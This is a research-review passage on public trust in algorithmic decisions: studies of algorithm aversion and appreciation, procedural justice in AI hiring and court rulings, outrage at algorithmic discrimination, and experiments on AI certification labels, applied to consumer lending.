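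Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward the advice. Someone who starts at 143 pounds, is advised 163 and moves to 152 has covered nine of the 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 0.45. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from people. The team also found this preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction between strangers. Researchers they asked to predict the results of the attraction experiment expected aversion to the algorithm.

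The two lines of work conflict less than their names suggest. In the weight experiment, nobody saw the algorithm err before taking its advice. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 studies also preferred the model, though later authors often cite those studies as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. People's preference also depends on what they compare the algorithm with, which was another adviser in the weight experiment but their own judgment in most of the 2015 studies. The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who were less accurate as a result.

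Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar result in a supplementary study of about 2,000 people for their 2016 paper. They offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others a stranger's, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles. When participants could not adjust the forecasts, 46% accepted the algorithm's and 21% accepted the stranger's. When they could adjust them by five percentiles, the shares rose to 69% and 41%. So people preferred the algorithm to the stranger at the same stated accuracy, and their wish to adjust a forecast had little to do with whether it came from an algorithm.

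Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. The evidence includes four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. How subjective a task seems depends partly on how it is presented. Boston University's summary of the research, also titled *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, describes an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice that drew more clicks when it presented choosing a partner as a matter of quantitative data. This may explain why Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms even for romance, since their participants had to give a number.

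Lending could seem like either kind of task. Estimating the chance of default is a calculation, while deciding whether someone deserves a second chance after a divorce or an illness looks more like judging character. A bank that stresses the calculation may make its model more acceptable without changing it.

### Where the dispute stands

Two meta-analyses from 2025, which pool many earlier studies, find that the average attitude toward AI conceals important differences between tasks. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) proposes that people's preference depends on how capable they think the AI is and whether they think the task needs attention to the individual. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes the test of this idea on 163 studies and over 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. They tended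 to favor it for detecting fraud and resist it for job interviews and medical diagnoses. The Consumer Reports survey found a similar divide within finance, where most people accepted AI that flags fraud but few accepted AI that decides on mortgages.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human in the same role, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the time. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. The meta-analyses differ on some details. One from MIT finds that people appreciate physical robots more than algorithms with no physical form, while *Not all AI is created equal* finds the most negative responses to robots.

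A general dislike of algorithms is therefore weak and probably fading. The 2015 result concerns only what people do after they have seen an algorithm fail, so a small average aversion across all kinds of studies does not contradict it. The effect of control has held up better than any general claim about aversion.

People may also be more reluctant to use an algorithm when they have to act on its advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarizes a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found no aversion among people who evaluated answers to economic questions. Surveys mostly collect evaluations, so they may miss some of the reluctance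 people show when they have something at stake.

### Distrust without an accuracy record

Calling algorithm aversion a mistake assumes that the algorithm is better and that people have some way of knowing it. Researchers disagree about whether the definition of aversion requires the second condition. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognizably the best option, while others apply it to anyone who disapproves of an algorithm that may be superior.

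In the 2015 experiments, people who saw both the model's and the human forecasts could compare them fairly, and most of those who then rejected the model were giving up money. People who saw only the model's forecasts learned that it often missed by a wide margin, but not how well they would do themselves. They should have guessed that the task was hard for everyone, but their doubts had some basis. The control group knew only that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model. They were right to choose it, but the same description would have given them equal reason to choose a bad model.

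Like the control group, a loan applicant usually has only the lender's description of the model and no record of its performance. If she doubts its accuracy, she may be mistaken but not unreasonable. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* found that the overall preference for human decision-makers came mainly from participants who believed that humans perform better. Evidence can change that belief, but it might not change a plain dislike of machines. The same research found no sign that people weigh fairness differently when the decision-maker is an algorithm.

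### What follows for assurance

Publishing accuracy figures may not be enough to correct mistaken beliefs about an algorithm's performance. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, in *Let the Machine Decide*, advise managers to show evidence that the algorithm outperforms people. But most of the 2015 participants who saw both sets of forecasts had received such evidence, one applicant at a time, and it did not persuade them. A summary might work better than a series of individual errors, although the 2016 participants, who were told the model's average error, were still reluctant to use it when they could not adjust its forecasts. They were not given the average error of human forecasters. A bank that publishes its model's error rate should at least put its loan officers' error rate beside it, or readers may compare the model with perfection.

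*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. It found a modest overall benefit, with the largest benefit coming from changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm. One method it recommends testing further is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. A lender could do that with a poor model as easily as with a good one, so it would increase use without helping people judge which models to rely on.

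Giving people some control over a decision has the same weakness. For a borrower, the nearest equivalent is the right to correct her file or ask a person to review the refusal. About half of the respondents to the Consumer Reports survey said that a simple way to appeal would raise their trust. The forecasting experiments support this, but they also show that a right to change the result by two percentiles won over nearly as many people as a right to change it by 10. A lender might therefore win acceptance with an appeal that almost never alters a decision. Publishing how often appeals succeed would help applicants judge whether the right to appeal is more than a token.

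These experiments offer only limited evidence about lending, because their participants were choosing a forecasting tool and were paid for accuracy. A woman applying for a car loan wants the loan, and a more accurate model may refuse her. She gets no share of the bank's gains from the model, and she cannot adjust her own score. Her position is like that of the applicants whose files were used in the first study, who were not asked whether they wanted the model.

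## Why people object to being judged by a machine: hiring and court experiments

Psychologists who study job applicants and other people judged by a system are interested in procedural justice, the fairness of the decision process as distinct from the outcome. A rejected applicant may accept the result if she thinks the employer treated her application fairly.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, describe two accounts of why people care about procedure. The first, which goes back to work by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in the 1970s, holds that people want some control over the outcome, so they value an appeal because it can reverse a mistake. The second, which Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed, holds that a fair procedure shows people that those in authority respect them. Older experiments support the second account.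 Robert Folger found in 1977 that people felt less unjustly treated when they had a say, even when it did not improve their results. Lind and two colleagues found in 1990 that people saw a procedure as fairer when they had a say, even when it came too late to change the decision.

If people want appeals only because appeals catch errors, an employer could offer proof that its system rarely errs, and applicants should be nearly as satisfied as they would be with a right to appeal. If they also want respect, that proof will leave some of their objections unanswered.

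### Experiments from 2016 to 2020

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, reported a September 2016 online experiment in which 228 Americans read about a managerial decision and were told that either a person or an algorithm had made it. Some of the decisions called mainly for mechanical skills, such as processing numbers, and others for human skills, such as subjective judgment.

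For the mechanical tasks, participants found the algorithm and the manager equally fair and trustworthy, crediting the manager's authority and the algorithm's efficiency and objectivity. For the human tasks, they found the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy, and it provoked more negative emotion. Lee had predicted the opposite result for fairness because subjective decisions leave more room for a manager's bias. Participants instead stressed that the algorithm lacked intuition, which is a concern about errors, and described being evaluated by a machine as dehumanizing, which is a concern about respect. The experiment could not show which concern mattered more.

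To look more closely at the complaints, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases in which a computer had made a decision against someone (*It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, 2018). The cases involved loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts.

Some of the 19 participants wanted the system to use more information, such as a borrower's credit score or the reason for an earlier default, and better data could address that complaint. Others objected to judging anyone by statistics about other people, however good the data. One participant, whose remark gave the paper its title, complained that a man's estimated 20% chance of success did not reflect his actual ability. Another objected to the lack of any "sense of negotiation". A few doubted that fairness applied to a computer at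 all, since it only does what people tell it to do.

Participants were more willing to accept a refusal when the explanation showed what the person could change, such as borrowing less. Binns and colleagues then compared four styles of explanation online:

- how much each factor counted for or against the person
- how much each factor would have to change to alter the result
- a similar past customer and what happened to that customer
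- statistics for people in the same demographic groups

In the third style, for example, the insurer denies Sarah, a careful driver, its cheapest rate and tells her that Claire, a customer with a similar record, had an accident the following year.

When 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, the differences between styles were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. When another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal, they rated the explanation about a similar customer lowest. The gap was most consistent between that explanation and the one that showed what would have to change for a different decision. Refused borrowers usually see one explanation at a time, so the first result is closer to their situation, although someone who applies to several lenders could compare explanations.

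People who thought the process was fair also tended to think the outcome was deserved, with a correlation of 0.69. Understanding the process was more weakly correlated with this belief, at 0.36.

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, studied personnel decisions such as promotions. They proposed that people see algorithms as reductionist because they think an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers, leaves out those that cannot be quantified, and so judges the rest out of context. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomized experiment with 1,654 people in an organization, participants judged an algorithm's decisions less fair than identical decisions by humans because they assumed that the algorithm used less accurate information.

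The researchers cite a case at Google, where engineers rejected a proposal to use algorithms for hiring and promotion even though management could show the algorithms were as accurate as people and more efficient. The case suggests that evidence of accuracy may not settle a dispute over whether the information is complete.

This explanation seems to favor the error-correction account, since inaccurate information leads to mistakes. But Newman and colleagues also note that denying someone a promotion without considering all the relevant facts is likely to feel disrespectful in itself. Asking people whether they want accuracy or respect may therefore not separate the two, because ignoring part of someone's record undermines both.

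Starke and colleagues reviewed research up to March 2021 and found 39 studies of how fair people think automated decisions are. The studies are hard to combine because researchers defined fairness differently. Some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to mean only which facts about a person a system may use, while social scientists usually meant something broader. Most of the studies were about fair outcomes rather than fair procedures.

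The evidence also comes from few places. Of the 39 studies, 23 took place in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. Almost all the rest were from Western Europe, covered several countries or did not name a location. Eleven studies were about criminal justice and seven were about work. Findings about respect might differ in countries where people expect other things from employers and officials, but the review cannot show whether they do.

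### The 2026 hiring experiment

Testing the two accounts requires varying both the procedure and how often the system errs, which few of the earlier studies did. Wang and colleagues varied both in a June 2026 experiment with 1,919 American job seekers recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. About three-quarters of participants believed that an AI system had evaluated them before.

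The researchers used a conjoint experiment, which measures what people value by having them choose between options that differ in several features at once. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair that they would rather have evaluate them. A computer set each system's features at random, so any difference in how often people chose systems with and without an appeal must be due to the appeal. Unlike the Consumer Reports survey, the experiment could also force tradeoffs, such as a choice between an accurate system without an appeal and a less accurate one with one.

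Each system had six features. The table shows how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over all combinations of the other five.

| Feature | Change | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | From AI alone to AI suggesting and a human deciding | +28.7 |
| Who decides | From AI alone to AI screening first and a human deciding among the rest | +25.7 |
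| Error rate | From 30% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected to 10% | +28.5 |
| Appeal | A human reviews the application again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | The applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Explanation | A meaningful explanation of the decision | +12.8 |
| Bias audit | An independent audit | +6.8 |

People chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that did not. Involving a human in the decision mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A bias audit also made systems more attractive, but less than half as much as an appeal and about a quarter as much as involving a human.

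That result differs from the Consumer Reports survey, in which about half of respondents said independent audits would raise their trust and about half said the same of appeals. A survey that lets people choose several options may not show how strongly they feel about each. The low ranking of audits makes sense for an individual applicant, who can appeal a rejection but gets no new decision from an audit. Audits are still important because appeals do not show whether a system is fair across applicants.

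People who had been evaluated by an AI system before wanted human involvement about as much as those who had not. Human involvement raised their chance of choosing a system by 26.9 percentage points, compared with 28.2 points for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People may get used to algorithmic errors, as Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler's work on grading suggests, and still want a person to decide.

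### Separating error correction from other reasons

Wang and colleagues tested the error-correction account by asking whether people valued an appeal more when the system made more mistakes. Appeals can help at most 10 of every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and at most 30 if it wrongly rejects 30%. Someone who wants an appeal only to correct mistakes should therefore value it much more at the higher error rate.

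A small study might find no significant increase because it had too few participants to detect one. The researchers guarded against this with an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than five percentage points would be negligible. They checked whether the whole range of plausible values, the 90% confidence interval, lay within five points of zero.

| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval |
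|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 points | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | +0.5 points | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | +1.0 points | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Bias audit | +1.2 points | −0.9 to +3.2 |
| Human involvement | −4.6 points | −6.7 to −2.5 |

The value of an appeal barely changed when wrongful rejections tripled, and the same was true of the opt-out, the explanation and the audit. The appeal provides the clearest evidence because its purpose is to reverse wrong decisions. An audit checks how errors are distributed across groups, not how many there are, and the experiment did not specify how accurate the human evaluation was for people who opted out.

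The effect of human involvement was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, whereas the error-correction account predicts that it would grow as errors rise. The researchers do not conclude that people want a human less as errors rise, because in an alternative statistical model the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. A human can see every application when the AI only makes suggestions, whereas nobody sees the ones it rejects when it screens first. Participants preferred the first arrangement by three points, but that preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common, even though the human could then have prevented more of them. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

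Wang and colleagues conclude that a simple wish to correct errors does not explain their results, and that applicants seem to value procedure partly for its own sake. Their conclusion agrees with the forecasting experiments, in which nearly as many people were won over by a token power to adjust a forecast as by a substantial one. The missing reason may be respect, but people might also value an appeal because they distrust any unaccountable system. The researchers raise two other possibilities, both compatible with a wish to correct errors because either could hide a real increase in the value of correction. Applicants may doubt that an appeal works well at a company whose system often errs, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

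Respondents may also have simply counted good features. Someone who gives a system a point for each feature marked "available" will value an appeal equally at every error rate, whatever her reasons for wanting it. The value respondents placed on each of the four procedural features changed very little with the error rate, which fits this explanation. However, 92% of participants correctly recalled afterward that the error rate had varied, and the experiment used a number of features and choices that earlier research suggests people can handle without taking shortcuts. Still, noticing the error rate is easier than working out how much an appeal is worth at each rate. The lowest error rate was 10%, so the experiment does not show how much people would value an appeal against a system that almost never errs.

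The choices were hypothetical, and participants could not reject both systems. The sample did not represent all American job seekers. The experiment also left out the time and effort that real appeals and human reviews take, and the chance that they fail.

In the same survey, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on a five-point scale, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted that employers had the right to hire this way and intended to apply anyway. A company that receives plenty of applications therefore cannot assume that people trust its system.

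### What a human reviewer adds

Wang and colleagues note that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, along with rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. These rights resemble the features that the job seekers ranked above a bias audit.

The job seekers learned only that a human review was available, not how well it worked. The paper cites other research suggesting that reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make an accurate system less accurate when they intervene.

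In one earlier study, people who had been refused a loan cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. In another, adding a human supervisor to an automated loan decision did not make it seem fairer. That does not necessarily contradict the hiring experiment, in which the human made the decision instead of supervising the system. If that difference explains the results, a bank that advertises "human oversight" may gain little trust unless a loan officer has the final say.

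### Explained court rulings and the wish to appeal

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people's responses to unfavorable court decisions made with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release on the study, 859 UK adults imagined receiving such a decision. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

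| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations raised trust considerably, but only to around the middle of the scale, and most of the wish to appeal remained. Together with the findings of Binns and colleagues, this suggests that having an explanation matters more than its style.

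The researchers attribute the effect to procedural justice, and especially to respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, argues that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. The study supports the respect account more directly than the hiring experiment does, because the researchers measured respect instead of inferring it from the part of the effect that error correction didn't explain. But the percentages rely on participants' ratings of their own feelings, and people who trust a court for other reasons may also report that it respected them.

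Participants became less willing to appeal the same unfavorable decision, which may not be an improvement, because nothing in the experiment as described made the ruling more accurate. Appeals are one of the main ways courts correct their mistakes. Suppose 100 people wrongly lose their cases, 60 appeal, and half of the appeals succeed, so the courts correct 30 errors. If explanations persuade 10 of the 60 not to appeal, the courts correct only 25, and five more people live with a wrong ruling while reporting greater trust in the court.

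Whether this happens depends on who stops appealing. A good explanation might reveal that the AI had relied on a wrong date or misread a contract, which would encourage appeals by people with a strong case and discourage them among people who had rightly lost. Total appeals could then fall while the courts corrected more errors. The trust scores alone cannot show whether explanations lead people to trust correct rulings more than wrong ones or merely reassure them, so researchers would need to vary whether the ruling was correct and compare appeal rates.

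Explanations can reassure people even when they are inaccurate. Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand for invented cases, without using a real model, and participants still took them seriously. They warn that some styles of explanation could make decisions seem more just by exploiting cognitive biases. A lender that tests several explanations and keeps the one that produces the fewest appeals might choose the most soothing one instead of the most accurate.

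People may have good reason to appeal even a clearly explained AI ruling. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal arguments could significantly influence every major AI model they tested, according to *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (Scottish Legal News, 2026). A person who argued badly the first time might therefore do better with a good lawyer. That can be true of human judges too, but an explanation of how the AI works would not show whether a better argument would have changed its recommendation.

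### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Discrimination by an algorithm angers people less than discrimination by a person, even though being judged by a machine can feel demeaning, according to *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). In one of the paper's eight studies, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women for software jobs. Some read that a human resources specialist had consistently given women lower ratings, and others read that a self-learning algorithm had done so.

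On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 73 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's. People also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings (59 versus 75), and that difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. The first 240 participants had shown a difference that could have been due to chance, so the researchers registered a plan to enlarge the sample. Five further experiments also found less outrage at algorithms. The gap was smaller in one of these, which had about 1,500 participants chosen to resemble the UK population.

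Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the gap was larger for those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI. Algorithms reduced praise as well as blame. When a company hired unusually many women, its praise rating was 42 if an algorithm was responsible, compared with 51 otherwise. An employer that adopts a fairer algorithm may therefore get less credit than one whose recruiters become fairer.

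Another of the studies shows that these findings are compatible with a dislike of algorithmic decisions. The researchers measured how angry people were at the company before and after they learned about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company, 0 to 100 | Human specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| After learning who screened résumés | 11 | 24 |
| After also learning of the discrimination | 60 | 65 |

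People were angrier at first with the company that used an algorithm. News of discrimination then raised their anger at that company by 41 points, compared with 49 points for the company that used a human. The difference between the final anger levels, 60 and 65, could have been due to chance. So people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, but they were no more lenient toward the company, at least when they had first considered its choice to use an algorithm.

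Both reactions may come from the belief that an algorithm has no mind. Lee's participants thought an algorithm lacked the judgment to appreciate a person, and participants in the research by Bigman and colleagues thought it was less capable than a person of disliking women. People rejected by an algorithm may resent its indifference, while observers may take that indifference as a sign that it meant no harm, even though women lose the same jobs whether a person or an algorithm rejects them.

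Weaker outrage could also reduce the pressure on companies to fix biased systems. Bigman and colleagues warn that it might weaken collective action against discrimination, and in their final study people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. An audit showing that a résumé-screening algorithm disadvantages women may therefore provoke less public anger than the same finding about a recruiter, which is a reason not to leave enforcement to public reaction.

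## Do certification labels raise trust? The seal experiments

Few loan applicants would read an audit report, even if the bank published one. A certification label, or seal, condenses the auditor's verdict into a mark that the bank can print on its application form. Know Center (2026), an Austrian research center, already offers a "Seal of Quality" for AI tools, services and models, which it presents as visible evidence of trustworthy AI. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether a label makes people trust a system more. Some found a clear increase and others found none.

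### The Swiss Digital Trust Label

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested an existing label, the Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a nonprofit foundation, had created it for digital services of all kinds. When a company requests an audit, outside auditors check the service against 35 criteria and a committee of auditing experts rechecks their report. The company must fix any failures before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits during that time.

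The researchers interviewed 12 people about the four groups of criteria and asked 302 others to rate each group's importance for AI from 0 to 100.

| Group of criteria | Number of criteria | Example | Average importance | Interviewees who found it meant what they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | Encrypt data in transit | 88 | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | 8 | Take responsibility for managing data properly | 85 | 9 of 12 |
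| Reliability | 9 | Keep the service running | 77 | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | Treat all users equally | 81 | 2 of 12 |

People considered fair user interaction important, but the criterion rarely meant what they thought. It also bars companies from using data to give some customers worse service or prices. Banks do something close to that by design when they set interest rates from credit histories, so it is unclear how the criterion would apply to lending. "Equal treatment" is just as open to dispute, because a bank can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another.

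The interviewees also noticed that the label did not cover accuracy. One wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. In the survey, 55% said the label addressed their concerns about AI and 21% said it did not.

The 302 survey participants matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated the same two systems again as if they had earned it.

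| | Before the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels matter most for high-stakes systems, where 63% of participants said they would prefer to see one. The trust ratings support this only weakly, because low-stakes systems started with higher ratings and had less room to improve. The label closed about 18% of the gap to a perfect trust score for high-stakes systems and about 20% for low-stakes ones.

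The researchers describe the effects as small to medium, with values of Hedges' g between 0.27 and 0.51. Here, Hedges' g is the average change in a rating divided by the standard deviation of the changes across people. The ratings themselves varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 31. Divided by that figure, the gain of 9.1 points in high-stakes trust is an effect of only about 0.3. The published value of 0.51 is therefore not comparable with effect sizes from experiments that compare separate groups of people.

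The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Everyone rated the systems, read about the label and rated them again, so the results cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of asking the same question twice. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers expected. Between the two ratings, the survey included a question on whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Those who had just said yes might have raised their second ratings to be consistent. A control group could have rated the systems twice and read something unrelated in between.

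The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owns the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs toward recruiting participants. The researchers state that they designed the study and analyzed the data independently.

### Labels that list their criteria

In three later experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked separate groups of people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some groups saw a label for trustworthy AI and an explanation of it, while others saw neither.

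Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales about their cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and their affective trust, the feeling that it means well. They also rated their intention to use systems like MyJob.

The second experiment added a detailed label that listed a European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third used the detailed label, a larger British sample and several fictional systems. The table shows how much higher average ratings were with a label than without one.

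| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 in the UK | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

Cognitive trust was 0.55 points higher with the detailed label than with the simple one, and affective trust was 0.41 points higher. But the detailed label only listed the requirements the certifier claimed to check, with no results for MyJob on any of them.

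The first two experiments used the same simple label, the same fictional system and the same kind of volunteers, recruited through social media and direct messages. Yet the gain in cognitive trust was more than twice as large in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The volunteers or the setting must have differed in some way, so the largest numbers in the table are the least dependable.

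The third experiment gives the best estimate, because its participants matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Its gain of 0.79 points in cognitive trust is about 0.65 standard deviations. That is about 13% of the scale's full range, compared with 9% for high-stakes trust in the Swiss survey.

Even that figure may be too high. Participants who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", and everyone read that some AI systems had one. The gap between the two groups therefore combines a reward for having the label with a possible penalty for lacking it. In practice, a bank without a label would be unlikely to tell customers that it lacks one.

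Half of the participants in the third experiment judged systems that screened job or university applications, and the other half judged systems that recommended music or television series. Participants saw the screening systems as much more consequential, but the label raised trust in both kinds by about the same amount. This agrees with the Swiss trust ratings after accounting for the different starting points.

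In the third experiment, participants who rated two unlabeled systems in a row gave the second almost the same cognitive trust score as the first (4.21 and 4.27), so answering the questions again did not in itself raise trust. This helps answer one objection to the Swiss study, though the Swiss participants may still have felt some pressure to be consistent.

### Experiments in which seals did nothing

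Other researchers have found no such increase. *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Explained or Certified?*, a summary of a different experiment by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that seals had no effect on trust among 436 participants, while explanations of how the AI worked improved people's understanding of it.

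Differences in study design explain part of the disagreement. People who rate the same system before and after reading about a label are bound to notice the label, whereas people who see it once might skim past it. That could account for some of the increase in the Swiss study, but not for the gains that de Almeida and colleagues found, because their participants did not rate the same system with and without a label.

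The label's issuer is a more likely explanation. In the third of those experiments, participants read that a foundation specializing in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label, that a panel of experts had checked the system, and that the criteria came from a European Commission group. They had no reason to doubt this and knew little else about the system. A bank's customer may see only a logo from an organization she has never heard of. If labels work by transferring trust from the certifier to the system, as the 2024 result suggests, that logo will do little to raise her trust.

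The link between trust in the issuer and trust in the system could also arise because some people are more trusting in general, and a person who trusts institutions may also trust AI, with or without a seal. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to see seals from different issuers, with the same description of the audit, and measuring their trust in the system.

Wischnewski and colleagues also asked participants what they expected from seals. The kind they wanted most and understood least was verification, which in computing usually means checking that a system meets its specification. Similarly, the Swiss interviewees valued fairness but did not agree on what it covered. Cryptographic proofs of fairness are verification in its strictest sense, so people may misunderstand what the proofs check and disagree about what fairness should cover.

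### Which certifier people prefer

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in the UK, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, how much they would approve of one type of certifier across eight uses of AI. The type of certifier varied between participants, but all of them read that it would test the AI against the same international principles, so the only difference was who did the testing.

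| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Nongovernmental organization (NGO) | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party, such as an auditing firm | 4.19 |
| The company itself, by self-declaration | 4.17 |

The government's lead over commercial auditors and self-declaration was statistically significant, but its lead over NGOs was not. The researchers chose the UK as a hard test because Britons trust their government less than people in other European countries do.

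The study found a preference for government certifiers when the AI was used for health or public safety, but not for social benefits or finance. The two financial examples used risk assessments to price mortgages and insurance, so the study gives a lender little guidance on which certifier to hire. However, about 100 people judged each certifier, so the study could have missed a modest preference.

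People rated self-declaration and commercial auditors almost identically, even though a company that certifies itself faces no outside check. A company's own badge might therefore win about as much approval as one from an outside auditor. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference between the two. They also cite research showing that many companies that declare their own AI principles take few concrete steps to follow them.

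The Swiss participants seemed to care much more about independence. When Scharowski and colleagues asked them in an open question who should award labels, 49% named the government, 37% an NGO and 5% a company. Interviewees said auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit.

The type of question probably explains the contrast. People answering an open question can think of all the candidates and pick the best one, while the British participants saw one certifier and said whether it was acceptable. In a pilot study with 302 people, Blösser and Weihrauch had asked each person to judge every type of certifier, and the preference for government and NGOs was stronger. A borrower looking at one bank's website is more like a participant in the main study, because she sees one seal and has no better certifier to compare it with.

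Both studies measured approval of the certifier, not trust in the system it certifies. Their results also may not apply to the United States, where only a third of respondents to the Consumer Reports survey said government oversight would raise their trust, while half said independent audits would.

### Systems without a label

A label on one company's system can also change how people see its competitors. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, each person rated two systems. One group saw the detailed label on only the first system, and the other group saw no labels. The table shows each group's average ratings of the unlabeled second system.

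| Rating of the unlabeled second system (1 to 7) | After a labeled system | After another unlabeled system |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Affective trust | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

Seeing a labeled system first lowered cognitive trust in the next one by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.47). The loss was more than a third of the 0.79 points the label had added to trust in the first system. Intention to use fell by a similar amount, and the loss of cognitive trust accounted for nearly 40% of that fall in a statistical model. The small drop in affective trust could have been due to chance.

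Customers would be right to distrust unlabeled systems in some markets but not in others. Suppose 100 lenders each use an automated model, and 50 of the models are fair by the certifier's standard. The certifier passes nine of every 10 fair models and one of every 10 unfair ones.

If all 100 lenders apply, 45 fair models and five unfair ones get the label. Only five of the 50 unlabeled models are fair, so customers have good reason to avoid them. Now suppose certification is voluntary and only 20 lenders apply, half of them with fair models. Nine fair models and one unfair one get the label, so it is as reliable as before. But 41 of the 90 unlabeled models, or 46%, are fair, which is close to the 50% a customer would have assumed without any labels. She would learn almost nothing from a missing label, so she would have no good reason to distrust lenders without one.

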